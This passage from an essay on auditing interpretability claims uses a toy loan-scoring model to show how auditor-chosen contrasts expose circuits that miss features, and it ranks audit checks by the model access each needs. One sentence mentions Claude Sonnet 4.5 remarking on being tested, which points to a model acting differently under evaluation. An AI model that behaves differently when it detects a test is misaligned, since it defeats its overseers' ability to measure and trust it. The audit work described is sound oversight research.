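An auditor who suspects something is missing can choose the corrupted input. Suppose the toy model also receives an applicant's age and postcode but ignores both. The developer compares applicants who differ only in income and reports that {income} is 100 percent faithful. The auditor starts with an applicant who has an income of 1, belongs to group 1 and scores 5, then asks for one more comparison.

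| What the auditor suspects | What the new contrast changes | New score | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond income | Income, from 1 to 0.5 | 4 | {income} still explains the whole difference |
| Something other than income matters | Group, age and postcode | 2 | The circuit is missing something |
| Group matters | Group only | 2 | The circuit is missing group |

The middle row shows that the auditor can keep everything the circuit is said to use and change the rest, without guessing the exact feature. They need to know what else the model receives, and several changes at once can cancel out. If the model also gave 3 points for living in a particular postcode, and the contrast took the applicant out of group 1 and put them in that postcode, the score would stay at 5.

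Drawing replacement applicants at random reduces the risk of cancellation. If one in ten applicants in the pool belongs to the other group, 29 random draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of that group. The auditor has to supply the pool, because a developer could provide one in which everyone belongs to group 1.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a mathematical reason to add contrasts. Adding experiments can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but can't enlarge it. In the paper's example, components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's normal output, and choosing the simplest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out {B}, because the model returns 1 but {B} alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in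 the same way, so only {A, B} is left. In the toy model, {income} and {income, group} both fit the developer's contrast, but only {income, group} also fits the auditor's.

The paper states that finding the right experiments in a large network is an open problem. An auditor can list the fields in a loan application, but there is no list of everything a language model might detect in a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested gave Anthropic a reason to investigate. Without such a clue, an auditor might never compare tests with real use. Auditors can also cherry-pick by trying comparisons until one makes the developer look bad, so they should record their own choices in advance.

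### How much access each check needs

A check that requires more access isn't always better at exposing an omission. In the toy example, an auditor could discover the role of group by submitting two applications and comparing the scores, whereas a stability certificate requires repeated searches inside the model and could still miss it. The table ranks the checks from least to most access.

| What the auditor needs | Checks this allows | What the auditor must still take on trust |
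|---|---|---|
| The report and a dated plan | Comparing the reported analysis with the declared one | That the developer hadn't already run the analysis |
| Results for every analysis on an agreed list | Reporting the whole range | That the developer ran the analyses correctly |
| Permission to query the model | Auditor-chosen contrasts, judged by the model's answers | That the developer will deploy the same model |
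| The network's design, the search code and the prompts | Null tests on fully random networks | The score the developer reports for the real network |
| The ability to read and change activations, and to rerun the search | Auditor-chosen corruptions, hypothesis tests of circuits and stability certificates | How many other circuits the developer found |
| The model's full weights | Null tests that randomise one block, and verification of replacement networks | How many replacement networks the developer tried |
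| All of the above and the developer's experiment logs | Checking for undeclared or unreported analyses | That the logs are complete |
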